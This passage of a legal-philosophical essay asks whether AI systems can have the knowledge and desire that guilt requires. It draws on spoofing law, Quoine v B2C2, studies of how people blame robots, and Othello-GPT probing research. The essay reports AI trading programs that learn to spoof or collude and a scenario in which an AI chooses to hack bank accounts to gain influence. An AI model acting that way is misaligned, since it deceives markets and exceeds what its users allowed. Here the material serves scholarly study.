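If the program's owner deploys it because he wants it to spoof, he is in Coscia's position. If he only should have seen the danger, Ashton thinks he might be negligent but would lack the higher state of mind that the more serious offences require. It is also hard to call him an accessory, because an accessory helps with somebody else's crime and a program cannot at present commit one. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator, has said that reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd infers that accidental spoofing by a learning program may not be a violation.

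An owner could discourage the pattern during training. When Byrd did this with the detector, the program's score fell below 0.1 and it still made around $20,000, roughly a third of what the unrestrained version made in the same comparison. An owner who took no such precaution might well be careless, but carelessness is not enough for this offence. Prosecutors continue to pursue human spoofers, and Appel reported on one such case in June 2026 in *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing scheme*.

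Price-fixing raises a similar problem because the offence usually depends on an agreement between competitors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews research in which trading programs kept up collusive profits "without agreement, communication or intent" by under-reacting to the information they had. In another study in the review, programs built on language models colluded more when the sellers could talk to each other, though this leaves messages that an investigator can read. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research on how AI traders with good information could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising.

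### Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge?

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to look for a state of mind behind trades that no human being chose, though the case was civil and mainly about knowledge. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software designed by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. The software needed market prices, and in case there were none, Boonen had set a fallback "deep price", at which it would sell one unit of ether for 10 bitcoin. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

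That month Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its programs, which then lost access to outside prices and stopped supplying the exchange with orders. With hardly any orders left, B2C2's software offered ether at the deep price. Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

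Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. Under this doctrine, a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. Singapore's courts may also give relief if the other side only ought to have known, provided it also behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

Four of the five judges examined Boonen's state of mind. His software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so they reasoned that the relevant knowledge was that of the person who had decided what it would do. They considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. The period after programming matters because an owner might learn of a mistake then and let the software run to exploit it. The judges asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting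 under a mistake would ever accept the deep price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

The majority decided that he had not known this and was not trying to exploit anyone. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect his company if something unexpected happened, and he had thought a sale at that price unlikely. They also held that the customers had been mistaken only about how reliably the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

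Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He objected that the majority's approach required either prophecy or a belief that every possible sale at the deep price would be a mistake. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if she had known what was happening at the time. Boonen sent an email the morning after the trades, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority set it aside because he wrote it after the trades. Lord Mance thought it showed that anyone who looked would have recognised the error at once, and he would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades.

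The majority fairly pointed out that both sides had agreed to let software trade for them without a final human check. But its test makes the defence very hard to use, because few programmers will have thought about a strange price in enough detail to know that only a mistaken buyer would pay it.

### Why purpose is harder to locate

If a learning program had arrived at the deep price on its own, the majority would have had much less to examine. The trial judge had left open how to treat a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the decision, asks whose mental state would count in that case. But whether a program is deterministic is probably the wrong test. Many trained programs give the same output for the same input once training is over, although nobody chose their individual responses.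 Boonen's mind was relevant because he had picked the number 10 and could explain why.

Lord Mance's approach would still work for a learning program, because it does not require anyone to have known anything at the time. A judge can ask what an imaginary trader who knew the facts would have realised. Lawyers already do something similar when they rely on constructive knowledge, which is what a person ought to have known.

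It is hard to see how the same method could supply a purpose. The imaginary trader could learn from the records of Byrd's program that its bids had misled other traders and that it had cancelled them. But if we asked her what the bids were for, she could only tell us what her own purpose would have been in placing them. Knowing all the facts settles most of what a reasonable person would believe, but much less of what she would want. A court can hold that someone ought to have known of a mistake, but it cannot find him guilty of spoofing on the ground that he ought to have intended to cancel his bids.

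The owner may also acquire knowledge and purpose at different times. If he reads last week's trading records and sees the pattern, he knows about it from then on. He has the purpose only if he then adopts the strategy, and he might leave the program running for another reason, perhaps because it also makes money from honest trades. A jury might not believe that was his reason, but it would at least be judging a human being's aims.

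## The robot that polluted the groundwater: what people ascribe to machines

A jury in the trading program case would be judging the program's owner, whereas Stuart and Kneer asked ordinary people to judge a machine itself. They compared the answers with people's judgments of a human and a company that had done the same thing. In earlier experiments people had been quite willing to blame robots, though many philosophers think this makes no more sense than blaming a traffic jam. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people blame robots because they ascribe a guilty mind to them.

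### Jarvis and the fertiliser

Every participant read a short story about Shill & Co., a farming company whose potato fields Jarvis manages. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. To increase the yield, Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis knows about the pollution in half of the versions and does not in the other half. If the season is dry, the pollution is severe and many people become seriously ill. If it is wet, the rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody does.

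That makes twelve versions, and each participant read only one. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 513 after removing those who failed an attention check or answered in under 15 seconds. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how far they agreed that Jarvis "knew" he would pollute the groundwater and that he "wanted" to.

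The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation in the ratings that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. Stuart and Kneer treat values below .06 as small. The last column shows how much the effect of the outcome depended on the kind of agent.

| Rating | Kind of agent | Knowledge | Outcome | Agent and outcome combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
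| Wrongness | .001 (not significant) | .189 | .018 | .025 |
| Blame | .038 | .219 | .002 (not significant) | .040 |
| "Knew" | .009 (not significant) | .574 | .002 (not significant) | .009 (not significant) |
| "Wanted" | .006 (not significant) | .132 | .000 (not significant) | .003 (not significant) |

Knowledge mattered most for all four ratings. Participants judged Jarvis more harshly when he knew about the pollution, whether he was a human, a robot or a company. They thought the action about equally wrong in all three cases, but blamed the robot somewhat less than they blamed the human or the company. Even so, average blame for the robot that knew was above the midpoint of the scale.

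The story had already told participants whether Jarvis knew, so the figure of .574 for "knew" mainly shows that they had read it carefully and were willing to accept that a robot could know such a thing.

### A desire that nobody mentioned

The story gives Jarvis one aim, to grow more potatoes, and doesn't state whether he wanted to pollute the groundwater. Anyone who ascribed that desire to him had to infer it, with little to infer it from except what he knew. When he knew about the pollution, participants agreed more that he wanted it, with an effect size of .132.

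This inference is sensible as far as it goes, because someone who has no idea that a fertiliser pollutes can't be using it in order to pollute, while someone who knows might be. Lord Bridge treated foresight in much the same way in *Moloney*. But the participants did not find knowledge very strong evidence of desire. Even when Jarvis knew, the average rating for "wanted" stayed below the midpoint for the human, the company and the robot, so people leaned towards denying that Jarvis wanted the pollution, although a minority may have been sure that he did.

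The ratings for "wanted" did not differ significantly between the three kinds of agent. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people by and large ascribed a guilty mind to all three to the same degree. That is a generous description of the result for desire, the conative part of a guilty mind, because on average people did not ascribe it to any of the agents. Participants may also have given similarly low ratings for different reasons. One might deny that the human wanted to pollute because he was only after potatoes, like the man who drilled into the wall only to put up a shelf. Another might deny that the robot wanted to pollute because she thinks robots don't want anything.

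A story in which the human plainly wants the harm would separate these reasons. Suppose Jarvis pollutes the groundwater to ruin the farm next door. Almost everyone would agree that a human Jarvis wanted to pollute it, and a researcher could see whether people said the same of a robot Jarvis.

Stuart and Kneer chose not to vary desire because, they explain, in most situations it makes no sense for an agent to do something knowingly while desiring that it not happen. But dentists knowingly cause pain that they would rather avoid, and the man who burned down his farm regretted his grandmother's death. Stuart and Kneer's story is itself most naturally read as one in which Jarvis would have been happy to get the extra potatoes without the pollution. An agent can also not care either way, and a third version of the story with an indifferent agent would have been useful.

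The experiment also leaves it unclear whether a perceived desire adds to blame. Participants who gave higher ratings for "wanted" tended to blame Jarvis more, with a correlation of .43, where 1 is a perfect match. But they also tended to give higher ratings for "knew", which correlated with blame at .63. In a rough calculation from the published correlations that holds the "knew" ratings constant, the correlation between "wanted" and blame is only about .07 across all participants and about .20 among the 181 who read about the robot. A perceived desire may matter more when people blame robots, but this is only a hint, because Stuart and Kneer did not design the experiment to test it.

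The size of the experiment also limits what the similar ratings can show. About 43 people read each version. Comparing two groups of that size gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which is probably about one point on a seven-point scale, and will often miss anything smaller. The overall comparison between kinds of agent is more sensitive because it pools four versions for each. Still, the lack of a significant difference does not show that people treat the three agents equally. To show that, Stuart and Kneer would have had to set the largest difference they were willing to ignore, then test whether their data ruled out anything larger.

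### Whether people mean it literally

People say that a car "wants" to change lanes without believing that it has desires, and they might say that a robot "knew" something in the same loose way. To find out, Stuart and Kneer showed participants the story again and asked them to rate four statements on a single screen:

- Jarvis knew he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis "knew" he'd pollute the groundwater, with the verb in quotation marks.
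- Jarvis had information that he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis was aware that he'd pollute the groundwater.

If people were speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred the weaker wordings for it, but they did not. The kind of agent made almost no difference to which wordings they accepted (.004, not significant). Stuart and Kneer considered two hypotheses on which people begin by taking the intentional stance towards a robot and then slide into judging it morally. On the moderate version, people would take back their claims about the robot's mental states once somebody drew their attention to them, while on the strong version they mean what they say. Stuart and Kneer think the result supports the strong version.

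The test is weaker than it sounds because participants did not have to choose between the statements. Anyone who thinks that Jarvis knew about the pollution will also agree that he had information about it. Ratings for *knew* with and without quotation marks correlated at .97, so many participants may have ignored them. Someone who uses *knew* loosely when talking about robots may also see nothing to correct.

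Some people may have no settled view on whether robots have minds. Datteri (2025) discusses the idea that two observers could ascribe the same mental states to a robot and make the same predictions, even if only one believes the states exist. He quotes Thellman and Ziemke's claim that people tend to explain robots by mental states "without reflecting on the reality of those states". If that is right, participants who agree that a robot knew something may not have taken a position on whether it has a mind.

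Agreement among observers would not settle that question anyway. People readily ascribed understanding and intentions to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI systems as human, attributes this to people's habits of interpretation rather than to anything the program could do.

More important for the desire part of a guilty mind, the test covered only knowledge. Stuart and Kneer never asked whether Jarvis "wanted" to pollute, in quotation marks, or had pollution as a goal, or merely behaved as if he wanted it. Yet they take ascriptions of both knowledge and desire at face value. The test gives some support for doing so with knowledge but none with desire, where a weaker wording would have been most useful because people very often use "wants" loosely about machines.

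### Less blame when people fell ill

When a human accidentally endangers others, people usually blame him more if somebody gets hurt than if nobody does. Stuart and Kneer found this pattern for both the human and the company when Jarvis did not know about the pollution. But participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented harm, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect.

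Their preferred explanation is that people want somebody to answer for a serious harm. A robot can't pay compensation or go to prison, so when people actually fall ill, participants play down the robot's guilt and keep looking for a human to blame. When nobody falls ill, they don't need to find a human and can blame the robot freely.

Stuart and Kneer suggest two other explanations in their preprint. One is that people use blame to teach. They blame the lucky robot because they want it to be more careful next time, but after a real disaster they want to teach the human they see as the real cause. The other is that people blame someone to make an example of them. Unplugging a guilty robot in public won't deter other robots, so it makes more sense to blame a human. As Stuart and Kneer point out, the second explanation would account for why the robot gets little blame after a disaster, but not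 why it gets so much when nothing has happened.

If the effect is real, it could cause trouble for engineers who use people's reactions to train robots. A robot that people blamed less for worse results might learn to take more risks with human health.

The evidence that harm reduced blame for the robot is mixed, though. The drop was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047, where the usual threshold is .05) and not significant when it did not know (p = .078). There is stronger evidence that the outcome affects blame for a robot differently from blame for a human or a company (effect size = .040, p < .001). It is fairly safe to say that harm did not count against the robot as it did against the others, but less certain that it reduced the robot's blame.

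*Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, a companion study by Kneer and Stuart from the same year, did not find the effect. The outcome made no significant difference to how much people blamed the robot. The study was not an exact repetition, because the robot in its story knew only of a 20% risk of pollution. Participants also rated the company that owned the robot. They thought it more wrong of the company to use the robot if people had fallen ill, and blamed the company slightly more, though the difference in blame fell just short of significance. This fits the idea that people look for a human party to blame after a disaster, but they did not blame the robot significantly less.

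### How much a robot has to understand

Kneer and Stuart designed the companion study mainly to find out how sophisticated a robot must be before people call it reckless. They gave each of 347 participants one of three descriptions of a robot. The simplest robot has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. The second also has those two concepts, can hold a conversation, and forms and tests hypotheses about what people are thinking. The third also has something like emotions, and learns "distress" by associating it with a low battery or an overheating motor.

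Participants rated how far the robot knew that it was putting people's health at risk, which Kneer and Stuart used as their measure of recklessness. How the robot was described made a large difference to this rating (.347) and a considerable one to blame (.131). The simplest robot scored lower on both than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other, so having something like emotions seems to have added nothing. Participants thought it about equally wrong for all three robots to use the fertiliser, even though they saw the simplest one as much less culpable.

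Kneer and Stuart conclude that people require a robot to have a "theory of mind", an ability to think about what others think and feel. That may be right, but the second robot also had extra concepts and could use language, and any of these might have changed participants' answers. The story about the simplest robot is also hard to follow, because the robot is described as aware of a 20% chance of pollution but has no concept of pollution. Participants who refused to say that it knew about the danger may just have been resolving this contradiction.

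This experiment adds evidence about knowledge but little about desire, because Kneer and Stuart did not ask what the robot wanted. Testing recklessness was a reasonable way to look for the minimum people require before they blame a machine, but the experiment does not show whether people would accept that a machine had acted with purpose.

### Harming "intentionally" without wanting to

A famous experiment by Joshua Knobe shows why we can't learn what people think a machine wants by asking them whether it caused harm intentionally. In *Side Effect*, he told 78 people about a company chairman who approves a new programme because it will increase profits. In one version the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help the environment. Either way, the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. When the environment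 was harmed, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it was helped, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally.

The chairman's attitude is the same in both versions, and he does not want to harm anything. Most people therefore called a harmful side effect intentional without any sign that he desired it. At least when judging a harm, people used "intentionally" more loosely than the students who read about David's coin used "tried".

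The Jarvis case closely resembles Knobe's, except that it involves potatoes instead of profits. The preprint by Stuart and Kneer lists a question about whether Jarvis "intentionally polluted the groundwater", but neither the preprint nor the published paper reports the answers. It would have been useful to know whether the people who doubted that the robot wanted to pollute still said that it did so intentionally.

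*You Did That on Purpose!* investigated the same effect in robots by comparing a human with a humanoid robot, which has roughly the shape of a person, and an android, which is built to look like one. The difference between good and bad side effects appeared for the human and the android, but not for the humanoid robot. The study suggests that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like.

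This result is a reason to be careful about using such judgments as evidence about machines, because making a robot look more human may change what people say it did on purpose without giving it new aims. The result doesn't necessarily mean that people thought the humanoid robot's harm was unintentional, since they could have treated good and bad side effects alike by calling both intentional, or neither.

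### Knowing more readily than wanting

Other researchers have found a difference between knowledge and desire where Stuart and Kneer did not. Stuart and Kneer report that Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle studied how people explained the behaviour of robots and humans when that behaviour was equally surprising, intentional and desirable. People were fairly comfortable mentioning the robots' beliefs and knowledge, but they mentioned needs and wants less often for robots than for humans.

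The two results are compatible. De Graaf and Malle studied the explanations people gave spontaneously, while Stuart and Kneer supplied the word "wanted" and asked for a rating. People may be reluctant to volunteer that a robot wants something, yet not object strongly when a researcher suggests it. De Graaf and Malle's method probably comes closer to how people describe machines unprompted. If Stuart and Kneer's story gave participants little reason to say that even the human wanted to pollute, the ratings were unlikely to reveal a reluctance to ascribe wants to robots.

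Research on whether people ascribe intentions to machines has produced mixed results. Stuart and Kneer describe an experiment in which Kneer found that people were as willing to ascribe an intention to deceive to a robot as to a human. In another, by Mikalonytė and Kneer, people accepted that an AI system could make art but would not ascribe artistic intentions to it. Perhaps an intention to deceive seems easier to recognise, because an observer need only notice that the robot has the right information and says something else. Whatever the explanation, people do ascribe at least some conative states to machines.

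Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, asked more directly about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In November 2024, 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups according to which ratings tended to go together. The group that included knowing, remembering, reasoning and doing computations averaged 4.60, the group that included having intentions and free will averaged 1.75, and bodily capacities averaged 1.12.

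These are averages for whole groups, so the gap between "knowing things" and "having intentions" may be larger or smaller. The division also doesn't match the two parts of a guilty mind, because "holding beliefs" and "having thoughts" fell into the low group along with intentions, although a belief is the standard example of an epistemic state. People may have been distinguishing between handling information, which they expect of a computer, and having a point of view. Still, the study suggests that most people would more readily say that a language model knows something than that it intends something.

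It also shows that a short video can influence such ratings. Before the survey, some participants watched a film of under five minutes that presented language models as companions, while others watched one about machines or tools, or no film. The companion film raised the average for the group of capacities that included intentions from 1.62 to 2.15, and for the group that included knowledge from 4.47 to 5.00. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 604 people in August 2025. Even after the companion film, the ratings for intentions and the capacities grouped with them remained near the bottom of the scale.

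### Sharing the blame

If people see more of a mind in a machine, they may blame its makers less. Joo, in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for real-life incidents between an AI system, its programmer, the company and the government. In one incident, photo software had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Participants also rated how much of a mind they saw in the AI on a seven-point scale. For each extra point, they assigned about four percentage points more of the responsibility to the AI and about three fewer to the company.

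The shares had to add up to 100%, so giving the AI a larger share meant giving someone else a smaller one. In a second experiment Joo removed that restriction and tried to make the AI seem more human by giving it a name, an age, a dog and a favourite film. She concludes that seeing a mind in an AI makes people more likely to blame it. Her findings don't depend on anyone thinking that the AI wanted to do harm. Her questions about its mind covered awareness, planning, intentional decisions, emotions and personality, but not desires.

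Whom people blame may also depend on the options a questionnaire gives them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors on harm involving generative AI, compares how jurors divide fault when the AI is one of the options and when it is not. The comparison is particularly relevant to courts, which can't currently make a machine pay damages.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, comes closest to varying a machine's aims. In their stories, an AI system makes money by hacking into bank accounts, and British and American participants rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. In some versions the user tells the AI to hack the accounts, while in others he only tells it to make money and the AI itself chooses to hack them. A second experiment swaps the roles, so the AI gives the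 instruction and the human carries it out.

| Role | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the other to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks accounts because told to | 87 | 47 |
| Tells the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Is told to make money, and chooses to hack accounts | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more in every role. The gap was largest when the party being judged had obeyed an instruction to hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that a human could have refused, so obeying implies that he shares the aim. An AI that obeys may seem to have no aim of its own. If so, people treat obedience as evidence of desire in a human but not in a machine.

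Another version gave the AI an aim of its own. After talking to the user, it works out that money would increase its influence over society, and it decides to hack the accounts for that reason. Participants blamed this AI almost exactly as much as one that was only trying to make money for its user, with averages of 73 and 74. In both versions the AI had chosen to steal, and that may have mattered more than what it meant to do with the money. Participants may also not have really believed that the AI had an ambition. Carro and Lagnado asked about blame, causation and what each party could foresee, but not about what the AI wanted, so the ratings don't show which explanation is right.

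In their last experiment, they split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the hacking was the AI's own idea, participants blamed the tool more than the model, by 79 to 70, the opposite of what we would expect if blame followed purpose.

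## The model that learned a board game: why knowledge is easier to ascribe than desire

In the survey by Chen and colleagues, people rated language models much higher on capacities such as knowing and remembering than on capacities such as having intentions. This could reflect a habit of speech or a real difference between the two parts of a guilty mind. Researchers can look inside a machine for evidence. The best-known attempt involves a small language model and the board game Othello.

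### A model that had only seen lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour. A square that is black now may have been white three moves ago, so anyone reconstructing the board from a list of moves has to work through the flips.

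*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3, and the model had to predict the next one. The researchers never gave it the rules, showed it a board or rewarded it for winning. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a version without any of the games that start with one particular opening move, which make up about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

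To test whether the model tracked the board, the researchers used a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's internal activity. The probe took the numbers passing through Othello-GPT partway through a prediction and classified each square as black, white or empty. The researchers trained it using the real board states as the correct answers, then tested it on positions not used in training. It got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for a probe on an untrained copy of the model.

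A successful probe doesn't prove that the model itself uses the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the model's activity, learn the rules of Othello and compute the board from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the same worry about this experiment, because Li and colleagues' most accurate probes were nonlinear and so could do some calculation of their own.

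Li and colleagues therefore edited the model's internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and let the model finish its prediction. The predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, whereas they should have stayed the same if the model made no use of the board. Measured against the edited board, the model's predictions over 1,000 positions contained an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 for its predictions from before the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

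*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy in which you are playing Othello and hear something outside calling out moves that are nearly always legal. You look outside and find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board exactly. You would conclude that whatever was calling out the moves had been keeping track of the game.

### Checking the probe

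Later research made the worry about clever probes less serious. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than directly tracking its colour. A linear probe, which can do very little calculation of its own, got 99.6% of squares right when it was trained to read the board in those terms. The researchers could also edit the model's internal record of the board by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activity, and its moves changed as they had in the original experiment.

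A high score can still mislead if the question is easy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated that someone who knew who had placed each disc could guess the board with about 80% accuracy without working out any flips. An earlier linear probe for black and white had scored 74%, which was no evidence that the model had worked out the flips. But the probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99%, which covers 92% of the gap between the simple guess and a perfect score.

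The result also extends beyond the original model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained several larger models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and in some cases they identified board positions with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

### What Othello-GPT knows, and whether it wants anything

Othello-GPT clearly holds information about the board. It also seems fair to say that it represents the board, since changing the relevant internal state changes its moves as a change to the board would. Whether it *knows* where the discs are depends on what knowledge requires. It does if reliable information that guides what a system does is enough, but if a knower has to be conscious or able to give reasons, these experiments can't show that it knows.

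The model's internal board does not explain all of its moves, either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the right moves before it had computed the full board. It may use shortcuts, since an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the real board fills up. Editing the internal board still changed the model's moves in late positions, which suggests that it uses the board as well. Whether a system uses the information it holds matters for a guilty mind. Suppose one part of a farming robot correctly predicts that a fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, but the part that chooses fertilisers never uses the prediction. The robot has the information, but it would be odd to say that it chose the fertiliser in spite of what it knew.

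Othello-GPT's knowledge is also simpler than a guilty agent's. A guilty agent has to foresee what an act will do. Nanda and colleagues found that the model represents which discs the latest move has flipped, so it tracks one effect of a move already made, but these experiments didn't test whether it looks ahead.

It is harder to say what Othello-GPT wants. Li and colleagues trained a second version on about 112,000 championship games, whose players were presumably trying to win. They mapped which squares most affected each version's choice of move. For the version trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. The researchers write that an experienced player "might be able to guess its goal". For the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as they would to an expert.

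We shouldn't conclude that the first version wants to play legally or that the second wants to win. The second version learned only to predict what good players do next. A spectator who bets on a champion's next move pays attention to the same features of the board, and she may not care who wins. We could try to distinguish trying to win from predicting by finding positions where champions usually blunder. A model that was trying to win should avoid the blunder if it can, while one that was only predicting should repeat it. The same problem arises with ordinary language models, which learn from text by people who wanted all sorts of things. Representing those desires would help the models predict the text, even if they had no desires of their own.

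### Goldstein and Levinstein's doubts about desire

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have minds, using Othello-GPT as a case study. They take five conditions for representation from philosophers' theories. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support sensible reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and come from a selection process such as evolution or training. They think there is "quite strong evidence" that language models represent the world.

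They find strong evidence that language models have something less demanding than belief, but they think it is still open whether the models have beliefs or desires, because both require stable dispositions to act. Some philosophers would add that a believer must somehow mark a claim as true, and researchers disagree about whether language models do this. Garg's results support the idea that they do. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers judged Spanish–English translations correctly 97% of the time, while a classifier trained only on the wording of the number statements did no better than chance.

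Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for doubting that the models have the right dispositions. One is that a language model only produces text, which may hardly seem like acting. They answer that some models now control robots, and that we would not doubt the desires of a person whose whole life took place in text. Coding agents, which write programs, test them and change their plans when something fails, also behave much like agents pursuing a goal.

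Another doubt is that the goals come from the user, which Goldstein and Levinstein say makes the agent's apparent desires "parasitic on explicit instructions". They don't answer this doubt separately, saying only that the agents' competence at long tasks is hard to dismiss. One could reply that people also come to want things because they were told to pursue them. An employee whose manager tells him to raise the potato yield may come to want a higher yield, and he can be guilty of what he does to get it. But the employee also has wants that nobody gave him, such as keeping his job, and these explain why he adopts the manager's goal. It is much less clear what plays this role in a language model.

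A third worry is that many agents start every session with no memory of earlier ones, so they have no lasting desires. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might be a separate agent. A session playing chess wants to beat you and has no interest in the poem another session wrote yesterday. This reply seems good enough for judging guilt, because a court asks what the defendant had in mind when he acted, as the German judges did in the Berlin racing case. A man who kills in a sudden rage may have wanted his victim dead for only a few seconds. Lasting desires would matter more in judging the agent's character.

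They also report Raphaël Millière's argument that training models to behave well makes them shallow, because it gives them tendencies that depend on the prompt rather than an ability to reason about what they ought to do. The original training text, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request may all conflict, and nothing settles which takes priority. People have conflicting desires too, so conflict alone doesn't show that a model has no desires. But if there is no pattern to which tendency prevails, it is hard to say what the model wants overall.

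Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour, which we would not expect of something pursuing a settled goal. They mention two possible replies. One is again that different sessions are different agents. The other is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. The second reply is too easy, because we could describe almost any answer as an attempt to please. To be worth much, it would have to let us predict which answers the model will give.

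### New evidence on stability

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested how much the wording matters. Nine models were given 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (where players try to identify the secret werewolf), and social science experiments with unknown results. Each case came with 16 questions, of which three asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease, and thirteen asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions came with instructions. For example, the model might be told to order a test if the chance of disease was above one in three, told that missing a case was twice as bad as a needless test, or offered a bet at two to one. These are all equivalent for anyone trying to get the best average result.

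Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. It largely could for the most capable models. They estimated the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were often more reluctant to act when the same choice was presented as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest ones.

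This weakens the objection from instability, at least for beliefs about well-defined questions. A further test on two models gives some support for treating sessions separately, since about half of the variation in a model's probability estimates for the same case depended on which line of reasoning it had just written out. But answers from one line of reasoning still helped to predict answers from another, so the sessions had a good deal in common.

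We can learn much less about desire from the results, because the prompt supplied the goal in most of the decisions. Smolin and Wilder told the model how bad each mistake was and worked out what it believed. To study desire in the same way, researchers would have to fix what the model believes and let it decide how bad each mistake is. One of the thirteen decisions in each area left this open, and the stronger models came close to following a rule of acting whenever their estimated belief passed a certain level. That pattern could reflect a consistent view of how much a missed case matters compared with a needless test, or a rule picked up from medical textbooks.

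### Why knowledge looks easier to ascribe

Knowledge is easier to ascribe than desire, perhaps because, as Stuart and Kneer point out, it has an undemanding sense that means just having information. For example, we can agree that Othello-GPT has information about the board without agreeing on whether it has a mind.

Having information is not enough for the kind of knowledge that guilt requires. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the idea that language models are a technology for passing on information, like photocopiers or printing presses. A library can contain a full report on what a fertiliser does to groundwater, but nobody would say that the library knew the groundwater was in danger. Othello-GPT is a better candidate for knowledge than the library because its information affects its moves. So when judging guilt, we should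 count a system as knowing something only if it uses that information in deciding what to do. This requirement is still modest, but it involves deciding, and it is hard to explain what a system is deciding without saying something about its goals.

A better explanation is that researchers can check a belief against the world. Li and colleagues could work out the true board from the moves, so they could train the probe and count its errors. Nobody has a comparable standard for desires, because a desire doesn't have to match the world. A researcher who suspects a model of wanting to win can't confirm it by looking at the board.

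This explains why knowledge is easier to find in a machine, but it doesn't show that desire is absent. Even for knowledge, the answer key isn't enough, because an agent can have false beliefs. When Li and colleagues deliberately edited the model's picture of the game to make it false, they had to rely on its behaviour to tell whether the edit had worked. Researchers could do something similar for desire by training models to have different goals and testing whether a probe can tell the models apart, but they would have to show that the training had given the models those goals.

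Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that if we know any two of an agent's beliefs, goals and actions, we can often work out the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so we can infer its beliefs from its actions. But we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. Smith and colleagues also think a model's beliefs are less stable than those of a person or an animal, since it may treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role. They are especially doubtful about which drives, if any, a model has, but they don't think its beliefs are easy to determine either.

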